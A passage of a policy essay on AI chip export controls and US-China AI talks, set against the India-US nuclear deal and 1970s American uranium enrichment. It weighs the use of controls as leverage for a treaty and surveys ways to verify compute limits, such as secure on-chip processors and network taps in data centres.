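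Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, estimated how much additional weapons plutonium India could make in its uninspected power reactors if it imported uranium for the others. They also examined the planned breeder reactor. One of them warned in the Belfer Center's *The India US Nuclear Deal* that India might be able to reserve all its domestic uranium ore for the military.

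The size of the effect depends on how much uranium India mines. If 13 reactors with 2,990 megawatts needed 300 tons a year, each 10 megawatts needed about a ton. Once the plan was complete, India would have 18 reactors running on natural uranium:

- The ten under safeguards would need about 205 tons a year, which India could import.
- The eight outside would need about 235 tons, slightly more than the mill at Jaduguda produced.

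Imports would therefore nearly halve the demand on India's mines, but at the old rate of mining, the uninspected power stations could use all the uranium that was left. India would have uranium to spare for weapons only if it opened more mines or ran those stations below capacity. It could also use the stations to make weapons plutonium. Before the deal, using uranium for weapons meant generating less electricity, and imports reduced that loss.

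Later figures are consistent with some of this relief. Ten reactors still ran on domestic uranium in 2012, and the government gave Parliament output figures for eight of them, starting in 2009–10. All eight were producing more by 2011–12, and one at Tarapur went from 59% of capacity to 91%. India was also increasing its domestic uranium supply, which may explain part of the rise, and higher electricity output from these reactors is not evidence that India made more bombs.

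Defenders of the deal said it opened far more than a token number of plants to inspection. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, replied that safeguards would be mainly symbolic unless India also stopped making material for weapons. An AI agreement that required inspection of only imported chips would have the same weakness, because China could use its inspected Nvidia chips for commercial work and run a secret project on its Huawei chips.

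### The American enrichment monopoly

India's home-built reactors did not need American fuel because they ran on natural uranium. Most reactors elsewhere need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7% to about 3%. The same process can raise the share above 90% to make bomb material. From 1969 to 1979 the United States met 70% to 100% of enrichment demand outside the Soviet Union, according to Mahrenholz and Quasebarth's *Uranium Enrichment* (1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office.

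The monopoly gave Washington influence over reactors it had not built. The U.S. State Department's secret 1974 *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* explained that countries buying American fuel had to accept American safeguards wherever their reactors came from. Their need to refuel then helped enforce those safeguards. An American offer of plentiful, low-priced fuel in the 1950s had also protected the monopoly by discouraging European countries from building a joint enrichment plant, though France later built its own.

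In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts because it was running out of capacity. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported that the commission's plants could fuel at most about 320,000 megawatts of reactors, while signed and pending contracts came to 364,000. The commission signed some of the pending contracts and offered conditional ones to 45 foreign customers, but accepted no other orders for four years.

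The closure affected foreign buyers much as a punishment would have, though the United States had not intended it as one. The interagency study warned that delay and uncertainty were pushing foreign customers to find other suppliers or build their own plants. Europeans had already started, with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founding Urenco in 1970 and France leading the creation of Eurodif in 1973. In March 1974, before the closure, American officials in Brussels reported little European interest in new contracts. The closure, like the 1973 oil crisis, therefore sped up a change that was already under way.

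By 1983 the United States supplied less than 60% of foreign demand for enrichment, and Mahrenholz and Quasebarth expected its share to fall below 35% within ten years. It charged $140 per unit, while foreign competitors charged $100 to $120.

As the monopoly weakened, suppliers began to compete partly on how few conditions they imposed. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil both an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States pressed all three buyers to cancel. South Korea did, but Brazil and Pakistan refused. SIPRI attributes the difference to South Korea's heavy dependence on the United States for its security, which gave Washington influence that did not rely on fuel.

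Congress tried to recover the lost influence by promising a reliable fuel supply to countries that accepted strict controls. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that these assurances either gave little incentive or had not been put into effect. It also said that building more enrichment plants would not settle foreign doubts about whether the United States was a reliable supplier. Beijing had similar doubts about the supply of American chips.

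The United States lost influence over safeguards when its allies replaced it as a supplier, but the allies' own plants remained open to inspection. Urenco's plants were under European and IAEA safeguards, and the main European suppliers joined the London group. If Huawei replaces Nvidia in China, by contrast, the new supplier will be from the country where treaty inspections are most needed.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

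Nuclear inspectors can check a reactor's records against physical material. They can weigh the uranium going in and measure the uranium and plutonium coming out, and a bomb takes roughly eight kilograms of plutonium. AI chips leave no comparable residue, so inspectors can count them but need other evidence to know what the chips computed. Someone can also copy the resulting file out of an inspected data centre, and nothing will be missing afterwards.

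Reactors also last much longer than chips. The Tarapur reactors joined the grid in 1969 and still needed foreign fuel 40 years later, so suppliers could keep attaching conditions to the same machines. A chip keeps running without further supplies from its maker. Because chips become outdated within several years, a seller could instead attach conditions to the next purchase, but only while the buyer still needed foreign chips. Permanent safeguards, which were valuable at a reactor, would have little value for a chip with a working life of five years.

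The United States was not racing India and wanted it as a stronger partner, so more electricity from Indian reactors did not threaten an American lead. Every advanced chip the United States sells to China may reduce the lead that the controls are meant to protect, so trading chips for inspections would put far more at risk than the deal with India did. India also accepted inspectors without gaining the right to inspect American plants, and China is unlikely to agree to that.

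India's shortage lasted through three years of negotiation between the two governments. China's chip shortage may not last that long, because Chinese factories are learning to make the memory that Huawei lacks. An offer of chips in exchange for inspections would lose much of its value as Huawei's output grew.

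## The 2026 US–China talks: leverage and trust

India opened reactors to inspectors because it needed fuel and Washington was willing to supply it in return. In 2026 Washington was withholding chips from China while the two governments talked about AI safety, so a similar trade was conceivable. Neither government publicly proposed one. The AI commitments they had announced by early December neither included verification nor relaxed any chip controls.

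### What the leaders agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for each country to warn the other of serious AI incidents.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to the term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which nearly match apart from the name. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November and open a channel for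 incidents.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

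American officials were careful to limit the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent was more expansive, saying later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

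Six days after that speech, the US government announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

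Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as calling for AI to remain under human control but mentions neither guardrails nor military uses. The details of the military commitment therefore come from the American side.

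| Commitment | What the governments have announced | What verifying it would take |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchanges of views, possibly on testing methods | Nothing, because it limits neither side |
| Incident channel | Direct warnings about serious incidents | A definition of an incident and a way to discover unreported ones |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's statement that both leaders favour them | A definition |
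| Humans in major military actions | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed | Access to military command systems |

Counting chips would not help verify any of these commitments. An inspector could know the location of every AI chip in China and still not know whether a human had approved a missile strike. Verifying the 2026 commitments therefore does not yet depend on the supply chain that export controls may be weakening.

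The dialogue's next session was due in November, but neither government seems to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff truce between their countries expires on 10 January, and they now have another dispute to settle over the new chip restrictions in the American defence bill published on 8 December.

### Chips at the negotiating table

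Beijing objected to the November chip rule within a day. The foreign ministry said such measures "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the measures departed from the leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

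These are the clearest official Chinese statements linking chip controls to the summits, but neither mentions the AI dialogue. Beijing did not threaten to stop discussing AI safety, and on 18 November, a day after both statements, Xi received Trump with unusual ceremony. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had never before met a foreign leader at the airport. One chip rule was evidently not enough to end the talks. But the talks required very little of Beijing beyond an exchange of views, and a similar dispute could still cause an agreement on inspections to fail.

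Washington was treating chip controls and AI safety as separate matters, though Bessent was well placed to connect them. He led the American side on the incident channel, and his department helped write the chip rule. After Shenzhen he said that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Some in Beijing may still hope to bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration and see the president as their best hope of stopping more. "It's very important for China," she says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If she is right, the controls give Washington leverage, because it could win concessions by offering to lift them.

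### The case for leverage and the reply

Some supporters of the controls want Washington to save that leverage for a treaty and lift the controls only as part of it, much as states reduce their arsenals under an arms agreement. They reason that Beijing will accept a joint limit on AI only if it expects to do worse without one, and that the controls make China more likely to lose a race. If Washington sold China all the chips it wanted before negotiations began, they argue, China would have a better chance of winning and less reason to stop.

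On this view, easing the controls now would also earn little goodwill. China has lived with them since 2022 and would not forget them, while the United States would lose the advantage they bring. The H200 sales give this view some support. Washington reopened the trade, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, probably in part because it doubted the supply would last.

Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China through its economic and military power but lacks China's trust, and that a deal needs both. They think lifting the controls would restore some trust, though not all of it. Similarly, when Trump partly reversed his tariffs in April 2025, markets recovered some of their losses even though investors knew he could change his mind again.

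The critics also point out that no US government has offered the trade. The Biden administration did not propose a joint pause when it imposed the controls, and the Trump administration opposes binding limits on AI. Beijing now publicly supports international rules more than Washington does. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called in September for the UN to play a central role. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses, and it has not offered to admit inspectors. Even so, more leverage over China cannot produce a treaty that the United States does not want.

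Another objection is that successful controls could make a treaty harder to reach. A treaty that set the same limit for both countries would require the United States to give up its lead, and the larger the lead, the harder that would be for Washington to accept. Beijing is unlikely to accept permanent second place, since catching up with the countries that once dominated China is central to the Communist Party's account of its purpose. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. That is one precedent with many possible causes, but it does not suggest that a large lead makes agreement easy.

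### Other things the controls could buy

Washington might use up its leverage before any treaty talks begin. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. These minerals go into chips, electronics and weapons. With the tariff truce also about to expire, the president could offer to relax a chip rule in return for minerals or farm sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already linked one such relaxation, the July 2025 decision to resume H20 sales, to a deal over rare-earth magnets.

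If Washington relaxes a chip control in exchange for minerals, it cannot offer the same concession for inspections later unless it first reimposes the control. Doing so would recover some leverage but confirm Beijing's view that American promises do not last. Frequent policy changes also make American commitments harder to rely on. In its April 2026 article, Chatham House complained that Trump had loosened controls on some chips while Congress was trying to tighten them, which left even allies unable to plan. A Chinese negotiator would have the same difficulty. If the defence bill passes with its 18-month ban on Blackwell exports, the president may also be unable to offer those chips without Congress.

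Chatham House also doubts that chips are worth as much as both administrations assume. Smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, and much of the economic benefit of AI comes from smaller models. All this would make a promise to lift the controls less valuable. But Chinese firms have been paying about three times the earlier price for servers with H200s, so the chips still matter to them.

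They may matter less to the Chinese government, which rationed H200s when it could have had more. A better offer would be to relax the controls on chipmaking equipment or high-bandwidth memory, because those controls limit what Huawei can produce. But that would also increase the supply of the chips that outsiders find hardest to count. Washington could reduce the damage by waiting until monitors were inside the Chinese factories, which is one practical reason to make such a concession only within a treaty.

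### When both sides would sign

A simple bargaining model shows where the arguments about leverage conflict. Each government signs an agreement only if:

value of the agreement − cost of being inspected > value of racing

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 points, losing it is worth nothing, and the added danger of racing takes 30 points from each side, whoever wins. A verified agreement that holds both to the same limit is worth 50 points to each before inspections are taken into account. Inspections reduce that value by 10 points for the United States and 35 for China, because China has more to lose by revealing how its chip industry works. The agreement is then worth 40 points to the United States and 15 to China.

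The value of racing to each country depends on its chance of winning. If the United States has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 − 30 = 30 points to it and 40 − 30 = 10 points to China. The controls raise the American chance and lower China's by the same amount.

| US chance of winning | US value of racing | Does the US sign for 40? | China's value of racing | Does China sign for 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
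| 50%, no controls | 20 | Yes | 20 | No |
| 60%, moderate controls | 30 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 80%, tight controls | 50 | No | −10 | Yes |

Both sides sign only if the American chance of winning the race is between 55% and 70%. Moderate controls lead China to accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse, as supporters of leverage argue, but tight controls lead the United States to refuse, as their critics argue. The value of racing to China and its value to the United States always add up to 40, so controls shift the advantage from China to the United States without making an agreement more valuable overall.

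At 80%, an unequal agreement could still work in theory. The United States would sign if it got more than 60 of the agreement's 100 points, which would leave China up to 40. After inspection costs, China would have up to 5 points, which is better than the −10 it would get from racing. But the deal would fail if China refused on principle to accept a lower limit than the United States.

Trust affects how much the agreement is worth to China. Suppose the moderate controls make Beijing more afraid that Washington will collect the inspection data and then break its word, and that this fear lowers the agreement's value by 10 points. China would then get 5 points from signing and 10 from racing, so it would refuse. The controls would have lowered the value of both racing and signing by 10 points. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about which of these effects is larger, and nobody has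 measured either.

American leverage shrinks as China develops substitutes for the restricted technology. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) cites estimates that chokepoints in the chip supply chain have a half-life of five to ten years. If the moderate controls add 10 percentage points to the American chance of winning, and half of that disappears in five years, the chance falls from 60% to 55%, at which point China no longer gains by signing an agreement.

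The offer also loses value as Huawei's output grows. The 879,000 chips that Washington licensed for China by May 2026 would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, they would equal only 5% to 7% of Huawei's output in 2030. Washington could offer better chips by then, so its leverage might not fall that far. That leverage may grow for the next year or so, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's performance lead over Huawei to widen.

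Substitution also makes an agreement harder to verify, which can lower its value to both sides. If a larger hidden stock of Chinese chips takes 10 points off the agreement's value to the United States, Washington signs only when its chance of winning is below 60%. If stricter inspections then take another 5 points off its value to China, Beijing signs only when the American chance is above 60%. No level of controls would then satisfy both. A government that waits for its leverage to peak could therefore find that an agreement is no longer possible.

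### Inspection as espionage

The drawbacks of being inspected deserve a fuller description than a single number. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

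*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this episode to explain why better monitoring might not lead to an AI agreement. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who have studied why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to its rival's activities to check compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Unlike a missile silo, which is large and has one purpose, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

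AI data centres fall between the two. They are easy to see, but one cluster may run a chatbot, a military programme and intelligence analysis. Daley notes that an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can deploy computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

Export controls make inspections riskier for China, because the United States could use what inspectors learned to improve the controls. Factory records showing the share of working dies, the source of the memory or the make of the machines would be excellent evidence for a verifier. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also use them to decide which supplier to restrict next. The bureau has already used a Chinese company's public statements about its military customers to justify sanctions. China might demand a promise that Washington would not use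 treaty data this way, but it would be hard to prove afterwards that a new control was based on other information.

Even the current talks have intelligence value. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who support the talks and say the meetings could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to say less.

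Daley expects these pressures to reinforce one another:

1. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The other government is then less sure that nobody is cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better AI could speed up this cycle. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also combine chip reports with power use, hiring and satellite images to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. Governments can also store the data, so each has to consider what its rival might learn from it with future tools.

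The third step is partly political because governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but they relied on uncertain assumptions about how easy it was to use. An opponent of an AI treaty could do the same with the calculation that 100,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 operations in under three hours. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that someone can assemble the chips and run them together without being noticed.

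Daley mainly proposes designing checks that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected country see what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state. Daley also wants joint technical tests before the two governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists preparing for a nuclear test ban did this, but they took two decades.

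A less ambitious agreement might be easier to reach. Daley considers one in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without limiting what either could build. Each side would then be less likely to be surprised by the other. But Daley concedes that if a short lead could become permanent, the side ahead would gain too much from secrecy to join.

The bargaining model gives a similar result. Suppose victory is less durable, so winning is worth 60 points and an equal agreement is worth 30 to each side. Even with an 80% chance of winning, the United States would get 20 points from signing and only 18 from racing. China would get −5 from signing and −18 from racing. The governments' beliefs about the value of winning may therefore matter more than the controls.

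### The case against any AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg think no useful AI treaty is possible, so they would not save the controls for one. In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, they argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

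Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Communist Party could ignore it at home. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. They think Beijing favours AI treaties because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and skilled people.

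An American laboratory that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks and press coverage that a Chinese state laboratory might avoid. This difference in enforcement is a strong reason to reject an agreement based on declarations alone. It is a weaker reason to reject one with inspectors in factories and data centres, because inspections are meant to detect violations by governments that cannot be trusted.

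The argument about general-purpose technology also proves less than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. It applies well to a treaty that forbids particular uses of a finished model, but a limit on training depends on chips and operating time, which inspectors can at least partly measure. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy needs similar information. They want controls to cover rented computing and chips already in circulation, and to enforce that, the United States would have to know who holds the chips and who is using them.

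Dodge and Hochberg say that China will join an agreement only if it expects to gain an advantage. In the bargaining model, something similar is true of both governments, but both can still gain from an agreement if racing is dangerous enough. They would have to show that the danger is small, or that cheating would cancel the benefit of avoiding it.

If they are right that no treaty can work, the United States loses no useful verification by pushing China to make its own chips. But the half-life they cite for the chokepoints' effect also limits their policy. The estimate comes from a part of the article that they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, with their editing, and they treat a half-life of ten years as achievable only with strict controls. Even then, half of the effect would be gone after ten years, and China would have a large chip industry that no foreign inspector had ever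 counted.

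## Proposals for keeping both uses

Dodge and Hochberg would give up on verification and compete as hard as possible. Other researchers have looked for ways to restrict China's computing power now without losing the means to check an agreement later. Some would change which goods the United States controls or what it asks of buyers, while others would change how inspectors check chips so that the manufacturer matters less.

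### Selling chips but not the tools to make them

The simplest proposal is to keep tight controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while selling China a limited number of finished chips. Chinese factories would struggle to expand, but Chinese firms could buy better chips than Huawei's. ITIF takes roughly this position. It opposes broad chip bans but credits the Biden administration with getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking machines. ITIF (2025) added in December that sales to China help pay for American research and make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to reach a competitive size. It expected the sales to delay China's replacement of American chips, not to prevent it.

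Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales to China in July 2025. He wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", as The Hill quotes him, so that Chinese firms would keep buying American chips.

Foreign sales would have to keep pace with Huawei for most of China's computing power to remain foreign-designed. On Epoch AI's forecast, that could mean selling about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. In its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would mean at least 12 million in 2030, too many to describe as a limited number.

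These sales would help a verifier less than the share of foreign-designed chips suggests. A verifier needs to know how many Chinese chips are missing from foreign records, and selling more Nvidia chips reduces that number only if Huawei makes fewer chips as a result. While memory supply limits Huawei's output, nearly all the benefit to verification comes from the controls on equipment and memory. Sales might start to help around 2028, if memory becomes plentiful.

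This weakens one argument against banning chips and equipment together, which American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* proposes. People on both sides of the debate over chip sales support the equipment controls. McGuire (2025), who later criticised the H200 approvals, told Congress that American competitiveness would suffer severely if China matched allied chipmaking. But these controls help Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. A factory full of Chinese machines would also be harder to assess from abroad, because foreign toolmakers would no longer know what was in it.

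Beijing decides how many chips to let in, which is the more immediate difficulty. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* calls the hope of keeping China "hooked" on American technology "fanciful". Beijing's handling of the H20 and the H200 supports that view.

Supporters can answer that Beijing let in some H200s when its AI companies ran short of chips, so American chips still appeal to Chinese companies. But if Beijing sets the quantity, it will probably let in too few to hold Huawei back.

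### Better access in return for checks

A government can also offer buyers more or better chips if they accept checks. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga designed a detailed version of this offer around the AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government withdrew in May 2025. Under the framework, a firm in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would have cut this to 200 in countries where smuggling was a concern, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the chips had a "High Security" certificate from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

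To earn the certificate, a chip's maker would have to show that BIS could regularly confirm the chip had not moved to a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful for activities such as training large models, especially if it did move. The security features would also have to be difficult to bypass. Advanced chips already have the functions needed for location checks, so chips could qualify that way after 60 days. They could qualify through performance limits after ten months.

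Under Burga's scheme, certified chips would get only the old allowance of 1,700, so the controls would be no weaker than before even if a security feature turned out to be easy to defeat. BIS made a similar trade in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets that standard. BIS could offer another such trade under its November 2026 rule, for example by letting audited data centres rent more than 760 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies.

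Parts of such a system already exist. BIS requires its "Data Center Validated End Users" to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note. They suggest running signal-delay checks continuously and following up with a video tour or a site visit when something looks wrong.

The conditions can also apply to whole countries. The Carnegie Endowment describes a "strategy of leverage" in which governments that want American chips might have to report AI incidents, protect models from theft and keep a register of their chips.

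The competitive disadvantage of selling chips depends on the buyer. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) proposes supplying partner countries with computing power below the frontier and keeping the most capable data centres in the United States and its closest allies. Chips sold on those terms help China only if they are diverted there. But negotiating the terms takes time. Microsoft complained about the wait for licences to supply its Emirati partner, G42, and Emirati sources told the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing was citing the delay as evidence of American unreliability.

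Burga and Egan both exclude China from their proposals. Burga does so because a determined state might defeat any security feature on the chip. Conditional exports of this kind would therefore give a treaty body good records in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates but none in China. Those records would still be worth having, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and a treaty would have to cover that use.

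Extending the offer to China would mean improving on the January H200 rule, which already attached conditions to each sale. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a seller can trade chips for only minor concessions, or ask for so much that the buyer goes elsewhere. A Chinese company would go to Huawei. Beijing might find the conditions easier to accept if it received the same inspection records as Washington and could ask for similar checks on some American sites.

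### A secure processor beside every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the checks under joint control. Each AI chip would have a small secure processor beside it, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, and neither government could change the processor's rules alone. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes making the design public so that every party can confirm it does what the others claim. Ammann works for the British research agency that commissioned the main reports on the idea.

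Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations without joint approval. The rule would work like this:

1. Engineers from both sides write the rule as software and check that it does only what the governments agreed.
2. Each government signs the software with its own secret key. The secure processor installs the update only if it carries both signatures.
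3. The processor watches the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It does this on site, so neither government receives the operator's code or data.
4. It counts the operations in a training run, including those on other chips working on the same run.
5. When the run reaches the limit, the processor blocks further training instructions until it receives a signed approval.
6. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the chip disables itself.

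Inspectors would not have to catch the violation afterwards, because the chips would refuse to carry on.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also propose that updates expire, so that nobody can keep running old rules, and that chips then fall back on a baseline set of rules. The two governments would have to negotiate this baseline carefully, because it could be all that remained if they later fell out and stopped signing updates.

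The harder problem is getting both sides to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways. Experts could review an existing design, but they might miss a subtle flaw, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards. The two sides could instead design a new processor together and make each other justify every choice. Or each chip could have two processors, one from each side, and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think using two processors might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. For four million H100s at $30,000 each, 10% would be $12 billion.

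Both sides would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which this sampling would miss 99.9% of the time. The random tests are therefore better suited to preventing large secret training runs than theft.

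The main competitive disadvantage for the United States would be China's veto, which would prevent Washington from adding rules to stay ahead and let Beijing block changes to the rules on American chips. In return, inspectors would get the same assurance from a Huawei chip as from an Nvidia chip, provided Huawei fitted the processors. Older chips without the processors would have to go on a register, so the stock China builds before an agreement would remain a problem.

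In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that researchers should stop prioritizing chips that two rival states can both trust. A saboteur can change how a circuit behaves by altering the chemical impurities in the silicon, without adding any parts, and even an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

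The double-processor design answers part of this objection, because neither side has to trust the other's processor. But both would still have to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different sides.

FlexHEGs are also some way off. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody had a working prototype of on-chip metering by April 2026, and that no published work had measured how much a secure processor would slow the chip by checking everything passing through it.

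### Checks that work on any chip

The remaining approach puts monitoring equipment around unmodified chips. If the equipment works as well on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's, replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would be less of a problem for inspectors, at least at sites they know about.

Cankaya's proposal relies on network taps. As data enters or leaves a group of chips, a tap computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors receive only the hashes. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed computer room at the site. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, re-run the chips' work and report whether it was allowed.

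Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple glass splitter sends the same light signal to the operator and the inspectors, so the operator can see exactly what the tap sends the inspectors. The sealed room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and a result is released only when their outputs match. Inspectors would still need guards and cameras to stop anyone from running a cable around the tap.

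Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of records. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At a site with 400,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 operations would use about a thousandth of a month's computing. If the share of false records matched the run's share of computing, 3,200 checks would probably expose it.

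Researchers are now turning parts of this into hardware:

- Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all the traffic in and out of a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
- Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.
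- Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers have mostly agreed on what a first working system should include. That system would still be far from ready for a treaty. One rack is a small test for a gateway meant to handle 100,000 chips or more. Both test sites use Nvidia hardware, so tests there cannot yet show that the method works on Huawei hardware.

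Training is also harder to monitor this way than a model's answers to users' questions. The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues sits on a data centre's outside connections, where it can catch someone sending out the results of secret work but cannot directly prevent the work. To monitor training as it happens, engineers would have to tap the much faster links between chips, and Amodo is still testing whether that is practical.

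The United States would give up little competitive advantage, because it could keep every export control while the work went on. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The main risk is that each country would learn how the other planned to catch it cheating. A country that wanted to cheat could then build a copy of the system and practise evading it in secret.

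Joint work before a treaty would help most with false alarms. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the software had a fault. If the two governments had already tested the system together, they would know how often innocent faults occur and could agree on how to investigate mismatches. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead have the treaty body lead much of this research after the agreement takes effect.

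Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of nuclear tests. An AI version could use a small cluster of Nvidia chips in one country and a small cluster of Huawei chips in the other, with neither cluster doing secret work.

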